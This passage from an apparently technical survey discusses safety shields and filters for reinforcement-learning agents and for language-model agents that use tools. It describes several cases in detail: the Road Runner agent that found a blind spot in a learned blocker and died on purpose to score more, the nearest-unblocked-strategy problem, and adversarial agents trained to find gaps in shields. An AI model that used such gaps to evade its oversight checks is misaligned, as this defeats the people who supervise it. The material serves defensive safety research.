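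The method's computing time has no upper limit, so it suits only agents that can safely wait for an answer. A factory robot might have minutes between decisions, but a drone that must correct its course many times a second has almost no time, and the number of possible futures would grow too fast for the program to analyse.

### Running the shield only where necessary

A shield has to check every action, so it can also slow down a trained agent. *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Corsi, Amir and colleagues, 2024) measured this on two navigation tasks. In the simpler one, Particle World, an agent moves around obstacles in two dimensions. Running the shield at every step multiplied the computing time by 31 to 40, although the shield changed only 5 to 11 percent of the actions.

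Turning the shield off for agents that seem safe would be risky. Corsi and colleagues trained more than 250 agents on each task and selected the five best. None of the five Particle World agents collided in 100 random trials, but a formal check of their neural networks found situations in which each would collide.

They therefore use formal verification to decide where the shield has to run:

1. A program divides the possible inputs to the network into regions and tests sample points to find regions that are probably safe.
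2. A verification tool checks each of these regions. It either proves that the network never chooses a forbidden action there or finds a counterexample, in which case the region counts as unsafe.
3. A clustering algorithm merges the unsafe regions, of which there were about 60,000 in Particle World, into fewer and larger ones. The merged regions may include some safe inputs, so the shield may run more often than necessary.
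4. During operation, the shield runs only when the current input lies in an unsafe region.

| Task | Shield always on: computing time | Shield partly on: share of steps | Shield partly on: computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particle World | 31 to 40 times as long | 29 to 45% | 13 to 22 times as long |
| Robot navigation without a map | 4.4 to 4.8 times as long | 1 to 62% | 1.5 to 3.6 times as long |

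The full guarantee holds for the Particle World agents. For the robot task, Corsi and colleagues skipped the second step to save time, so the shield may be off in regions that are only probably safe.

Verification took about two hours per agent on a cluster with 160 processors. This is acceptable for a finished agent, but any further training changes the network and requires a new proof, so the method is too slow to use throughout training.

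The multiples in the table are relative to the decision time of a small, fast neural network. If the network takes 0.1 milliseconds, a 40-fold increase means 4 milliseconds per decision, which is fast enough for a robot that makes ten decisions a second. The time saved matters more for machines that must decide more often or have weaker processors.

### Removing the shield after training

A designer could avoid this runtime overhead by using the shield only during training. This works only if the agent has learned to behave safely without it. The game-playing agents described earlier did much worse once researchers removed their masks, and the Snake experiments show the same problem with shields.

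Könighofer and colleagues trained four versions of a reckless snake, whose rewards encouraged it to cut off its opponent. One trained without a shield, and another trained with a shield that blocked moves with a collision risk above 1 percent. The other two had *informed shields*, which also subtracted 100 points for each blocked action. One informed shield blocked moves with a risk above 1 percent, and the other blocked only those above 50 percent. After 270,000 training steps, each version played 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with the 1 percent shield.

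| Training | Wins without shield | Average reward | Wins with shield | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 78.1 | 913 | 96.0 |
| Plain shield, 1% | 698 | 39.1 | 906 | 93.3 |
| Informed shield, 1% | 776 | 60.3 | 919 | 97.5 |
| Informed shield, 50% | 741 | 45.1 | 925 | 96.9 |

When tested without a shield, the agent trained without one won most often. With the shield on, all four agents did about equally well, and the differences in wins are small enough to be due to chance. Training with a shield therefore gave the final agent no clear advantage in this game, though it produced higher rewards during training.

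The plain shield's result is easy to explain because, as with a mask, the agent never experienced the consequences of a blocked action.

More surprisingly, subtracting 100 points for blocked actions didn't solve the problem. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the penalty comes too early. An unshielded snake that enters a dangerous corridor crashes a few moves later, so it first learns that the last move was bad and then gradually learns to avoid the moves that led to it. The informed shield penalises the snake at the entrance to the corridor, several moves before a collision would happen. The snake then has to learn from the positions of both snakes what makes this corridor worse than another.

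Another reason may be that the shielded snake has little experience of dangerous positions. Once the shield is gone, a single mistake can put it in a position it has never learned to escape.

A second snake, which earned more for apples and nothing for cutting off its opponent, gave similar results. When all versions played without a shield, the one trained without a shield had the fewest collisions, although the strict informed shield led to considerably fewer than the other shields. During training, the snake earned slightly less with the 1 percent shields than with the 50 percent shield, because the stricter shields kept it away from apples whenever there was a slight risk of a collision. This gave the opponent more time to finish its own apples.

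### Fading the shield out

Carr and colleagues had more success by removing the shield during training instead of afterwards. They trained agents with the shield for 1,000 episodes, then either switched it off completely or applied it with a probability that fell gradually from 1 to 0. The gradual method let agents occasionally experience the consequences of an unsafe action while the shield still prevented most unsafe actions.

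The table shows the average number of violations across the six tasks for agents that trained for 5,000 episodes with the REINFORCE algorithm. An episode can contain at most one violation.

| Shield | Violations during training | Violations after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Always on | 0 | 0 |
| Switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Faded out | 27 | 5 |

The gradual method prevented over 99 percent of the violations, and its agents earned about as much reward as those that kept the shield. By the time the shield began to fade, they had already learned a safe way to reach the goal, so they had little to gain from trying anything else.

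This is consistent with the Snake results, because Könighofer and colleagues removed the shield from agents that had finished learning, while Carr and colleagues let theirs keep learning as the protection decreased. The additional experience involved 27 violations, each of which would be a crash if the agent were a real drone. Carr and colleagues recommend fading mainly when a shield is too conservative, for instance because it forbids some states that are undesirable but not dangerous.

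### Run-time assurance in aerospace

Aerospace engineers use the term *run-time assurance* for a component that monitors a controller's commands and changes the unsafe ones, much like a post-shield. Hamilton and colleagues ran an ablation study, changing or removing one component at a time to see its effect. They trained 880 agents with four types of run-time assurance filter and five ways of recording corrections and penalties, using one on-policy algorithm (PPO) and one off-policy algorithm (SAC). They repeated each combination with ten random seeds and tested every agent with and without its filter.

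They concluded that training with a filter always carries a risk of dependence, and that PPO benefited more from the filter than SAC did. A well-designed reward function was still essential. *Explicit simplex* filters, which switch to a backup controller when the system is about to leave a precomputed safe set, helped learning the most. Filters that make the smallest possible change to the command helped less. This agrees with the benchmark by Krasowski and colleagues, where replacing unsafe actions worked better than projecting them.

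*Learning When to Act* (2026) reports an ablation for controllers that choose both a command and how long to wait before the next one. Longer waits are better because they require less communication. The table shows the average wait in seconds with and without run-time assurance.

| System | With run-time assurance | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.385 | 0.266 |
| Cart balancing a pole | 0.308 | 0.167 |
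| Quadrotor drone | 0.281 | 0.222 |

Without the filter, the cart and the drone also strayed two to three times as far from their targets by one measure. The filter improved both communication and control, so in this case limiting the agent helped it do its task. But the experiment removed the filter and its penalty together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. It also doesn't show whether an agent trained with the filter could perform well once the filter is removed.

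Another test in the same study shows how much a controller can come to rely on its filter. When the wait was fixed and the pendulum agent learned only the commands, the filter overrode it on 80.6 percent of steps, so a standard controller issued most of the commands.

### Use on physical machines

Krasowski and colleagues surveyed research up to 2023 on methods with hard safety guarantees. They started with 620 papers, of which 47 met their criteria. The totals below count each paper once, by its most realistic test.

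| Method | Physical experiment | High-fidelity simulator | Neither | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | 3 | 11 | 7 | 21 |
| Projection | 3 | 10 | 3 | 16 |
| Masking | 0 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| All | 6 | 26 | 15 | 47 |

Only about one paper in eight (six in total) included a physical experiment. Two involved aerial vehicles, two driving and two robot arms. None used masking, probably because earlier masks worked only for discrete actions, while most physical machines need continuous ones.

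The survey excludes shields that only limit the probability of harm, and it predates later work such as the 2024 quadrotor flights described in the previous section. But even a successful laboratory flight is weak evidence about a machine that must operate for years among people. The count measures how far researchers had taken these methods and gives little information about what companies use in their products.

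Krasowski and colleagues name several obstacles to practical use. Checking actions can take too long for machines with many continuous state variables, and designers need expertise in verification. The safety rules in most studies are also simple, such as keeping a drone stable or reaching a goal without a collision, whereas a car has to follow traffic rules that depend on the situation. The car's perception system also needs verification.

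The 2026 software by Pranger and Könighofer still has to store every state of the model individually, which restricts it to small problems. They plan to use a more compact representation and to generate models automatically for Isaac Lab, a robot simulator.

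## Testing whether agents exploit gaps in the rules

A correct shield prevents the harms its specification describes. It doesn't change the agent's objective, so an agent that maximises reward will take whichever allowed action leads to the most reward, even if that action causes some other harm.

### The best remaining option

Suppose a delivery drone can reach a customer by three routes.

| Route | Reward | Harm |
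|---|---|---|
| Through a narrow gap between buildings | 10 | Collisions, which the rule forbids |
| Low over a school playground | 9 | Danger to children, which the rule doesn't mention |
| Along an empty road | 7 | None |

Without a shield, the drone learns to fly through the gap and never crosses the playground. A shield against collisions closes the gap and prevents collisions as intended, but the drone then learns to cross the playground on every flight. It never uses the road because that route earns 2 points less.

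The agent can do this without understanding the rule or looking for a way around it. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* proves that training converges to the best policy the shield permits. Here that policy crosses the playground, so a better learning algorithm makes the harm more certain. A mask can also increase flights over the playground after the agent has stopped learning. If the agent's policy chooses the three routes with probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 percent, and the mask blocks the first, which goes through the gap, the other two rise to 75 and 25 percent. Flights over the playground then more than double.

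Blocking the gap increases another harm only if the best remaining route does more of that harm than the gap did. Small changes to the example remove the effect:

- If the playground route is worth 6 instead of 9, the drone takes the road.
- If the route through the gap also crosses the playground, closing the gap doesn't add any playground flights.
- If the agent never tries the playground route during training, it may settle on the road.

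The shield may also be worth having despite the shift. If a flight through the gap does 50 units of damage on average and a flight over the playground does 5, the shield still prevents 90 percent of the damage. If the numbers are reversed, the shield multiplies the damage by ten.

### The nearest unblocked strategy

Researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, call this worry the *nearest unblocked strategy*. According to the article of that name on Arbital, a reference site for the field, an agent blocked from one behaviour may turn to a very similar one just outside the prohibition. The article compares this to businesses that respond to a new law with a practice that is barely legal.

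A comment on a related post, *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, gives the example of Eurisko, an early AI program by Douglas Lenat that devised strategies for a naval wargame. After changes to the rules, Eurisko several times found a new strategy close to the old one.

Arbital expects the problem under three conditions, which shielded agents meet to different degrees:

- *The agent selects behaviour by its results.* Reinforcement learning does this by design.
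- *There are too many similar behaviours to check.* In noughts and crosses, a designer can forbid the centre square and confirm that none of the other eight works almost as well. Nobody can check every flight path over a city this way.
- *The designer has no complete definition of a good outcome.* The rules of chess define winning, so a chess program needs no growing list of prohibitions. No such definition exists for a considerate delivery flight.

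Many shield experiments use grid worlds small enough for a designer to check every option the shield still allows. These experiments are therefore unlikely to reveal many gaps in the rules.

The article concludes that AI systems should choose from a whitelist of behaviours people have actively approved, rather than from everything except a list of bad ones. A maximally permissive shield doesn't provide such a whitelist, even though its permitted set resembles one. It blocks only what its rule requires it to block, so the agent can still cause harms the rule doesn't cover. Verifying each action before permitting it doesn't prevent those harms, because the verification checks only the same rule. A true whitelist for the drone would be a set of flight corridors that someone had inspected, though this would exclude good routes that nobody had considered.

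Choosing the permitted behaviour closest to the forbidden one isn't always a problem. In a demonstration by Könighofer and colleagues, an unshielded drone chose the narrowest route, and shields that allowed a 3 or 5 percent collision risk within 20 steps moved it only slightly further from the buildings. This was acceptable because the shield measured collision risk directly, so it permitted only safer paths. If the rule had only banned certain cells, the drone could have complied by flying just beside them.

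### Three sources of gaps

A specification gap can come from the rule, the environment model or the sensors.

| Source | Example | Does the safety proof still apply? | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A harm missing from the rule | The rule covers collisions but not playgrounds | Yes | Measure the harm directly |
| A wrong environment model | The wind is stronger than the model allows | No | Look for events the model rules out |
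| A misread state | The camera misses a glass wall | No | Compare the sensor's reading with the true state |

Feng and colleagues make the last two sources explicit by defining a *compatible environment*, in which the shield's model correctly describes how the environment changes and a mapping translates each environment state into the state the shield works with. They guarantee nothing without both conditions. A harm that the rules omit is harder to notice because it can occur even when the environment is fully compatible and every theorem holds.

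When an agent misreads its state, a shield often has to trade progress for safety. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) tested a shield for an aircraft that taxis by camera. The shield improved safety but sometimes left the aircraft with no permitted action. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) tested shields on a taxiing task with adversarial perception errors. With one shield, the agent failed in 12 percent of runs and got stuck in 56 percent. With a more conservative shield, it failed in 8 percent and got stuck in 78 percent. On a refuelling task, the agent never failed with another shield under one type of error, but only because it got stuck in every run.

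A gap in the rules can cause harm even if the agent doesn't exploit it. An agent exploits a gap if the harm that gets through earns it reward and therefore becomes more common as it learns. The *Seaquest* shields failed when oxygen ran out faster than expected, but this wasn't exploitation, because the researchers changed the oxygen rate only after training.

### The Road Runner exploit

One response to an endless list of prohibitions is to have a program learn what they have in common. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* imagines a cleaning robot whose owner forbids it to break white vases, then blue ones, then red ones, and suggests that the robot should infer a rule against breaking vases. (Its author later wrote that they no longer really agreed with the post.)

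Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, tested a learned prohibition on three Atari games. Their method had three stages:

1. A person watched an untrained agent play for about four and a half hours. Whenever the agent was about to do something catastrophic, the person substituted a safe action, and the agent received a penalty.
2. The researchers trained a neural network, the *blocker*, to imitate these decisions. They set its threshold low, so that it would block some safe actions rather than miss a dangerous one.
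3. The blocker replaced the person, and the agent trained at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

The blocker was a classifier trained on examples rather than a shield computed from a written rule, and nobody had proved anything about which actions it would block.

The researchers chose what counted as a catastrophe in each game. In Pong, it was moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, it was shooting the agent's own barriers, and in Road Runner, it was losing a life on the first level. Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. Agents with the blocker caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still played well.

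Road Runner was harder because an agent can score more by dying at the right moment. It then repeats part of the first level, where it scores more than it would on the unfamiliar second level. An early version of the blocker kept deaths rare at first, but after 16 million frames the death rate rose almost to that of an agent without oversight. Videos showed the agent running along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waiting there for the coyote to kill it.

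This position looks different from the rest of the game, which Saunders and colleagues presume is why the blocker failed to recognise the danger. Training also helped the agent find such mistakes through random exploration, because the agent was penalised for each attempt the blocker caught but gained the extra points without a penalty when the blocker missed one.

Deaths and reward rose together only after the agent found the corner. The death rate had also risen briefly several times before that, but reward fell in those periods, so those failures were not exploitation.

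The researchers then examined the 20,000 frames used to train the blocker, spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels and trained it again.

| Road Runner agent | Deaths per frame |
|---|---|
| No oversight | 0.005 |
| First blocker, after the exploit | 0.002 |
| Blocker trained on corrected labels | 0.0001 |

Human error in the labels caused much of the problem, since correcting them cut deaths by a factor of 20. But at the lower rate, an agent would still die about 1,600 times in 16 million frames.

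### Why the Pong blocker held

Saunders and colleagues tested the Pong blocker on agents it had not been trained with, including one that had earned rewards for entering the forbidden zone. The blocker stopped every attempt to enter the zone, and all the agents still mastered the game.

This is a much stronger test than watching an ordinary agent, which may never try anything dangerous. But Pong's forbidden zone is very easy to recognise, because it depends only on whether the paddle is near the bottom of the screen, and 120 labelled examples were enough to learn this. In Road Runner, the agent could die in many different ways and had an incentive to try them.

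Even ordinary Pong agents still tried to enter the blocked zone about once every 100 games after they had mastered the game. To find out why, the researchers varied whether the agents acted at random and whether they continued to learn.

| How the agent acted | Still learning? | Attempts per game |
|---|---|---|
| Drew actions at random from its policy | Yes | 0.012 |
| Always took its most probable action | Yes | 0.079 |
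| Drew actions at random from its policy | No | 0.003 |
| Always took its most probable action | No | 0 |

Attempts to enter the zone became rarer only when learning stopped, which suggests that the agent was forgetting. Once it avoided the zone, it no longer received the penalty, and later updates gradually overwrote what it had learned. The probability it gave to a forbidden action varied between one in a billion and 30 percent.

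Entering the zone earned no reward, so these repeated attempts weren't exploitation. But they mean a blocker must be reliable for as long as the agent learns. At 0.012 attempts per game, 10,000 games contain about 120 attempts, so a blocker that misses 1 percent of them would let through about one.

### Learned filters since 2017

The Road Runner agent succeeded by moving to a situation that the blocker's training data covered poorly. Newer filters have the same weakness, especially when they use a *world model*, a neural network that predicts the consequences of actions.

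*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives the example of a simulated car that must avoid two areas. The training data contain no examples of the car entering one of them. When the world model simulates the car driving into that area, it predicts that the car will suddenly reappear in a safe place, so a filter based on this prediction does not intervene.

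To address this, they train several networks to predict the next state and measure how much the networks disagree. The filter treats any action with too much disagreement as a failure, even if the predicted outcome looks safe. They set the limit using familiar data, which guarantees few false alarms on such data. But if the networks all make the same mistake about an unfamiliar danger, the filter can still allow a dangerous action.

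*When World Models Lie* (2026) compares predictions with what happens and makes the filter more cautious after large errors. This helps when errors build up gradually, but less when the first error is a crash. *FAITH* (2026) keeps old records of unsafe and nearly unsafe situations in the filter's training data so that the filter doesn't forget them as the agent's behaviour changes.

*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) points out that a network that compresses camera images can give a safe and an unsafe state the same internal description. The filter must then treat both states alike, so it either blocks a safe action or permits a dangerous one. More data can't help if the filter never receives the information that distinguishes them. Of the three designs the paper compares, a separate network trained to encode safety information confused such states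 least. With this design, the filter also blocked the fewest safe actions and the agent reached the most goals.

### More curb hits with a driving filter

In *ShieldNN*, Ferlez, Elnaggar and colleagues (2020) built a filter from a mathematical model of a car and a control barrier function. They used an algorithm to verify that a safe steering angle always exists. The filter corrects only the steering, because its barrier function doesn't depend on speed.

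The test used a driving simulator with stationary pedestrians as obstacles. The car earned 100 points for reaching the end of the road. Hitting a pedestrian or the side of the road lost it 100 points and ended the episode. The table shows how often three trained agents hit an obstacle in 200 test episodes.

| Training conditions | Filter off in test | Filter on in test |
|---|---|---|
| No obstacles, no filter | 99.5% | 0.5% |
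| Obstacles, no filter | 8.5% | 0% |
| Obstacles and filter | 44% | 0% |

Across these tests and others with shifted obstacles, the filter reduced collisions by 99.4 to 100 percent. Ferlez and colleagues attribute the remaining collisions to differences between their model and the simulated car.

However, training with the filter left the agent more likely to hit the curb. Both agents trained with obstacles hit it in every episode at first. After 6,000 episodes, the agent trained without the filter hit the curb in 8 percent of episodes, and the agent trained with the filter hit it in 30 percent.

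The curb collisions look like a side effect rather than exploitation. Hitting the curb carried a 100-point penalty, so the agent had no incentive to do it, and the collision rate fell during training. Ferlez and colleagues offer a simpler explanation: steering away from a pedestrian points the car towards the side of the road. The filter's correction therefore contributed to the harm, and an agent that was not trying to maximize reward could have the same problem.

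Even so, the study shows that preventing one harm can increase another. The rule covered obstacles but not curbs. Late in training, the agent trained without the filter still hit obstacles in 47 percent of episodes, while the agent trained with it hit almost none. This made the trade-off favourable in the simulation, but it would be less favourable if people were standing on the pavement.

It is unclear how large the effect is in a fully trained agent. Ferlez and colleagues report more curb hits in both training and testing, but the agent trained with the filter completed the whole track in the main test when the filter was on.

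### Shields computed from written rules

No research from 2025 or 2026 appears to report an agent learning to exploit a gap in a formally synthesized shield. This is weak evidence that such shields are hard to exploit, because few experiments could have detected such behaviour. Pranger and Könighofer, for example, report reward and violations of the listed rule, so an agent that did some other harm would look successful on both measures. They also built their shields from models that matched the environment exactly, which left no modelling error to exploit.

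The mine pump experiment by Georgescu and colleagues comes closest to testing an incomplete rule. The researchers tried shields that enforced both the high-water rule and the methane rule, and two that each enforced only one. Agents under these partial shields never satisfied the full specification, even in training, and in this respect did no better than agents without a shield.

The partial shields therefore gave no protection against the harm their rules didn't cover. But the agents don't seem to have gained from ignoring the missing rule, so this isn't a case of exploitation either. Agents under the partial shields averaged training rewards of −882 and −816, compared with −807 for agents under a shield with both rules.

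A convincing demonstration would need a task in which the agent earns more reward by causing a harm the rules don't list, as in the playground example. Researchers could easily build such a task in a grid world. The demonstration would confirm the argument about remaining options, but it wouldn't show how often rules have such gaps in real applications.

### Agents that try to cause violations

A designer can search for gaps by training an agent to find them, as Saunders and colleagues did in Pong. With a synthesized shield, the test needs a simulator that records the true state separately from the shield's sensors and model:

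1. Keep the shield fixed and replace the task reward with a point for every true violation of the listed rule. If the shield promises zero risk, a single success reveals a wrong model, a misread state or a programming error. If it permits some risk, compare the violation rate with the promised limit.
2. Give the point for an unlisted harm instead, such as flying over a playground. The result indicates how much of this harm the permitted set allows.
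3. Train a third agent on the ordinary task and measure the same harm. This indicates whether the task reward leads an agent to the gap.

In the drone example, the first agent finds nothing, while the second and third cross the playground at every opportunity. The third agent's behavior shows that the gap matters in practice. If the playground route were worth only 6 points, the third agent would take the road, but a later change to the reward could make the gap matter again.

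An adversarial agent that finds no flaws in a shield may have learned badly. The designer can check this by adding a flaw to a copy of the shield and seeing whether the agent finds it. It is better to test with several different agents than with one, and to give the worst result more weight than the average.

*Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies both ideas to competing robots. In one simulated game, two four-legged robots race for opposite ends of a field, and a robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. The researchers trained a safety filter against an opponent that tried to make the robot fail, then trained the robot to play with the filter on.

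Each method's score was its result against its strongest opponent in the test pool. Against the paper's own robot, that opponent's win rate exceeded its loss rate by 11 percentage points. Against the eight alternatives, the margin was between 54 and 75 points. This score measures weaknesses in the robot's play, not gaps in its filter. Even with the filter, the robot broke a safety rule in 10 percent of games, so training a filter against an adversary evidently doesn't replace testing the finished system.

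Adversarial agents also save human labour. Saunders and colleagues needed about four hours of oversight in Pong because the untrained agent attempted catastrophes often. Once the agent had learned to avoid them, only about one frame in 100,000 contained an attempt. At 0.8 seconds per frame, collecting the same 120 examples from the trained agent would have taken about 110 days.

### Measuring what the rule leaves out

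A designer can measure many more harms than a shield can prevent, because measuring them requires only a record of what happened, not a model of the future. In *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* (2021), Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues wrote 42 safety properties for 31 Atari games and tested the best agents then available. The agents violated most of the properties, which their high scores had not revealed.

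The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises logging real task metrics separately from the training reward. It describes a drone that earns reward for providing network coverage and learns to hover near users while its battery runs dangerously low. For a shielded drone, the log could include battery level, noise, distance to people and time spent over private land. Someone other than the rule's author should help choose these metrics, since the author is likely to overlook the same harms when choosing metrics as when writing the rule.

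The designer should then compare these measurements with and without the shield, and at several points during training. If a harm increases along with reward, exploitation is a plausible explanation. But if the harm reduces the agent's reward, as each curb hit did, the shield's corrections are a more likely cause.

### Monitoring assumptions and reviewing the edge

Some shields stop restraining the agent once their model's assumptions fail, so the model needs its own monitor during training and use. Georgescu and colleagues used such a program to detect broken assumptions. A designer can also look for exploitation by using the monitor to count how often assumptions fail as the agent learns. A rising rate suggests that the agent's own behaviour is breaking the assumptions, especially if reward rises too, while a constant rate suggests that the environment differs from the model whatever the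 agent does. The monitor can miss a failure if the sensor readings are wrong, and it can't detect harms that the rule doesn't cover.

Some harms will be missing from every list, so people also need to watch what the agent does. They can't watch everything, but given the argument about remaining options, they could start with steps where the shield blocked the agent's preferred action and with permitted actions that come close to the limit. An agent may repeat rejected proposals simply because they aren't penalized, so the reviewer should also look at what the agent did after each rejection.

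A reviewer can also compare the places that agents visit with and without the shield. The reviewer ranks them by how much visits increase when the shield is added, then watches recordings from the top of the list. In the drone example, the playground would go from no flights to all of them, so it would top the list even if nobody had thought of playgrounds when writing the rule.

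## Enforcing permitted actions for language-model agents

A language model writes text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each token from a softmax over its vocabulary. The vocabulary is a large but finite set of actions, so a designer can mask tokens in the same way as a game-playing agent's actions.

A language-model agent can call *tools*, which are programs it runs by writing their names and arguments, such as to search a database or refund a payment. A designer can therefore restrict the tokens the agent writes, the finished calls, or both.

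### Masking tokens

In *grammar-constrained decoding*, the designer writes a grammar that defines every valid output, such as all well-formed database queries. Before each token, a program works out which tokens could still lead to a valid output and gives all others zero probability. According to *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025), most of the programming difficulty arises because tokens don't line up with the grammar's units, so one token may cover half a keyword or parts of two. Speed is no longer much of an obstacle, because with the method in *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026), a masked model generates text almost as fast as an unmasked one after some preprocessing for each grammar.

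The mask checks whether a valid ending exists, but not how likely the model is to reach one. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows the consequence with strings of five binary digits. The grammar allows 00000 and every string that starts with 1, for 17 valid strings in total. The unmasked model picks 0 or 1 with equal probability at each step.

| String | No mask | Redraw until valid | Mask |
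|---|---|---|---|
| 00000 | 3.1% | 5.9% | 50% |
| Each of the 16 strings starting with 1 | 3.1% | 5.9% | 3.1% |
| Each other string starting with 0 | 3.1% | 0% | 0% |

Redrawing preserves the model's relative probabilities among the valid strings, so each of the 17 has probability 1/17. Under the mask, both first digits are permitted, and each has probability 1/2. After a 0, the mask forces four more zeros, so 00000 has probability 1/2. The 16 strings that start with 1 share the other half.

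The exact correction multiplies each permitted token's probability by the chance that the unmasked model would then finish validly. That chance is 1/16 after a 0 and 1 after a 1, which lowers the probability of starting with 0 to 1/17. This calculation is infeasible for a real grammar, so Özgü and colleagues train a small program to estimate the chance from 1,000 unmasked outputs per grammar. On average, the program reduced the distortion, measured by KL divergence, to between a fifth and a quarter of its original level, and generating text took at most 1.25 times as long as with plain masking. *GrammarRL* (2026) instead trains the language model with the mask in place and rewards complete outputs, so the model can learn which permitted tokens lead to poor endings.

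### Effect on accuracy

*Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) proves that a mask can't lower the chance of a correct answer if the prompt stays the same, the model has already finished its reasoning, and the mask permits the correct answer. The probability of that answer changes from P to P/Z, where Z is the product of the shares of probability that the mask keeps at each step of the answer. In the digit example, Z is 1/16 for 00000 and 1 for 10000. The mask therefore makes a correct answer 16 times as likely if 00000 is correct and leaves the chance unchanged if 10000 is, whereas redrawing would nearly double the chance in either case.

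Nguyen and colleagues attribute most of the accuracy losses in earlier studies to comparisons between different prompts and output formats. In one of their experiments, six models had to join the last letters of several names, and masking only the final answer raised accuracy by 2.8 to 5.8 percentage points.

The proof doesn't cover masks that also restrict the reasoning. In *From Hallucination to Structure Snowballing* (2026), a model had to review its own answers in a fixed format, and its accuracy fell from 50 to 38 percent. Masking made 23 correct answers wrong and 11 wrong answers correct, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.059). *The Constraint Tax* (2026) warns that a model with fewer than 3 billion parameters may need free text for intermediate steps, and that a rigid format can lead it to give correctly formatted but wrong answers. A designer can reduce this risk by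 letting the model reason freely and masking only the answer.

### Checking each tool call

A well-formed call can still do harm, for example by sending a confidential file to a stranger. Take the rule "never send a file before it has been approved". For each file f, it reads

```
¬send(f) W approve(f)
```

The operator W, "weak until", forbids sending until approval comes, and forever if it never comes. The automaton for this rule has two safe states and an error state:

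| Current state | Event | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Not approved | Approval succeeds | Approved |
| Not approved | Agent calls "send" | Error |
| Approved | Any call | Approved |

A program outside the model runs a separate copy of the automaton for each file, so that approving one file does not release another. Before executing a call, the program looks up the state the call would lead to, and blocks the call if that is the error state. It can then stop the agent, consult a person, return an error message or substitute another call, such as a request for approval.

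This version still lets an agent edit an approved file and then send it. Adding a transition from "approved" back to "not approved" after every edit prevents this.

Blocking forbidden actions may not be enough for an agent to complete its task. Yang, Raman and colleagues (2023) point out in *Plug in the Safety Chip* that blocking leaves the model's preferences unchanged, so the model is likely to propose a similar action again. Their system therefore adds an explanation of the violation to the prompt.

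*MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) describes a shield that computes which tool calls are unsafe and which bring the agent closer to finishing. If the model's token probabilities are accessible, the shield can mask the tokens of unsafe calls and make those of useful calls more likely. Otherwise, it blocks unsafe calls and returns written advice. It also blocks the agent from ending the session while a required step is missing. The paper reports that small open models with this shield followed company procedures better than unshielded commercial models did.

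### Violations, completed tasks and delay

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests rules about the order of tool calls on 115 retail and 50 airline tasks in simulated customer service. One rule requires the agent to identify a customer before opening that customer's order. Before each call, a solver checks whether the calls so far, plus the new one, can still satisfy all the rules. If not, the model has to write a different call. Kamath and colleagues prove that every call that passes this check keeps the sequence of calls compliant with the rules.

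The table compares agents with and without this enforcement. A task counts as completed only if the agent also followed every rule.

| Model and task set | Followed all rules: without | With | Completed: without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, retail | 37.7% | 100% | 25.5% | 53.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35.3% | 100% | 17.3% | 35.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0% | 100% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
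| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 100% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5, retail | 91.9% | 100% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% | 100% | 38.0% | 42.8% |

The perfect compliance is expected, given the proof. The gains in completed tasks are harder to interpret, because an unrestricted agent got no credit for finishing a task by breaking a rule. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the airline tasks, enforcement removed violations from 30 percent of runs but raised completions by only 1.5 percentage points, so most of those runs ended in failure without a violation.

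With Qwen3-32B, an average task took 480 seconds with enforcement and 333 without, an increase of 44 percent.

Simpler checks are much faster. In *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025), each rule consists of a triggering event, a condition to check and a response. Checking the conditions took 1 to 3 milliseconds on average, while the agents ran for 10 to 25 seconds. In a simulated household, agents without the rules carried out dangerous instructions, such as pouring water onto a laptop, up to 79 percent of the time, depending on the category. With the rules, they carried out none, and their success on safe tasks fell only from 58.6 to 54.3 percent. But Wang and colleagues wrote the rules from the benchmark's descriptions of the dangers, so the result is little evidence of how well such rules would work against dangers that nobody has listed.

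When Kamath and colleagues tried AgentSpec on their tasks with Qwen3-32B, the agent followed all the rules in 84 percent of retail runs and 79 percent of airline runs. They attribute such violations partly to AgentSpec's rule language, which can't refer to data held by the tools, such as who owns an order.

These systems step in only when a call would break a rule. That is too late for a rule such as "don't leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on", because a robot has to turn back before the time is up. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) predicts violations using a Markov chain, a table of transition probabilities between simplified states, estimated from 30 recorded runs per task. It intervenes when the estimated probability of staying safe falls below a threshold.

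| Response | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop the agent | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop the agent | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop the agent | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop the agent | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn the agent in its prompt | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

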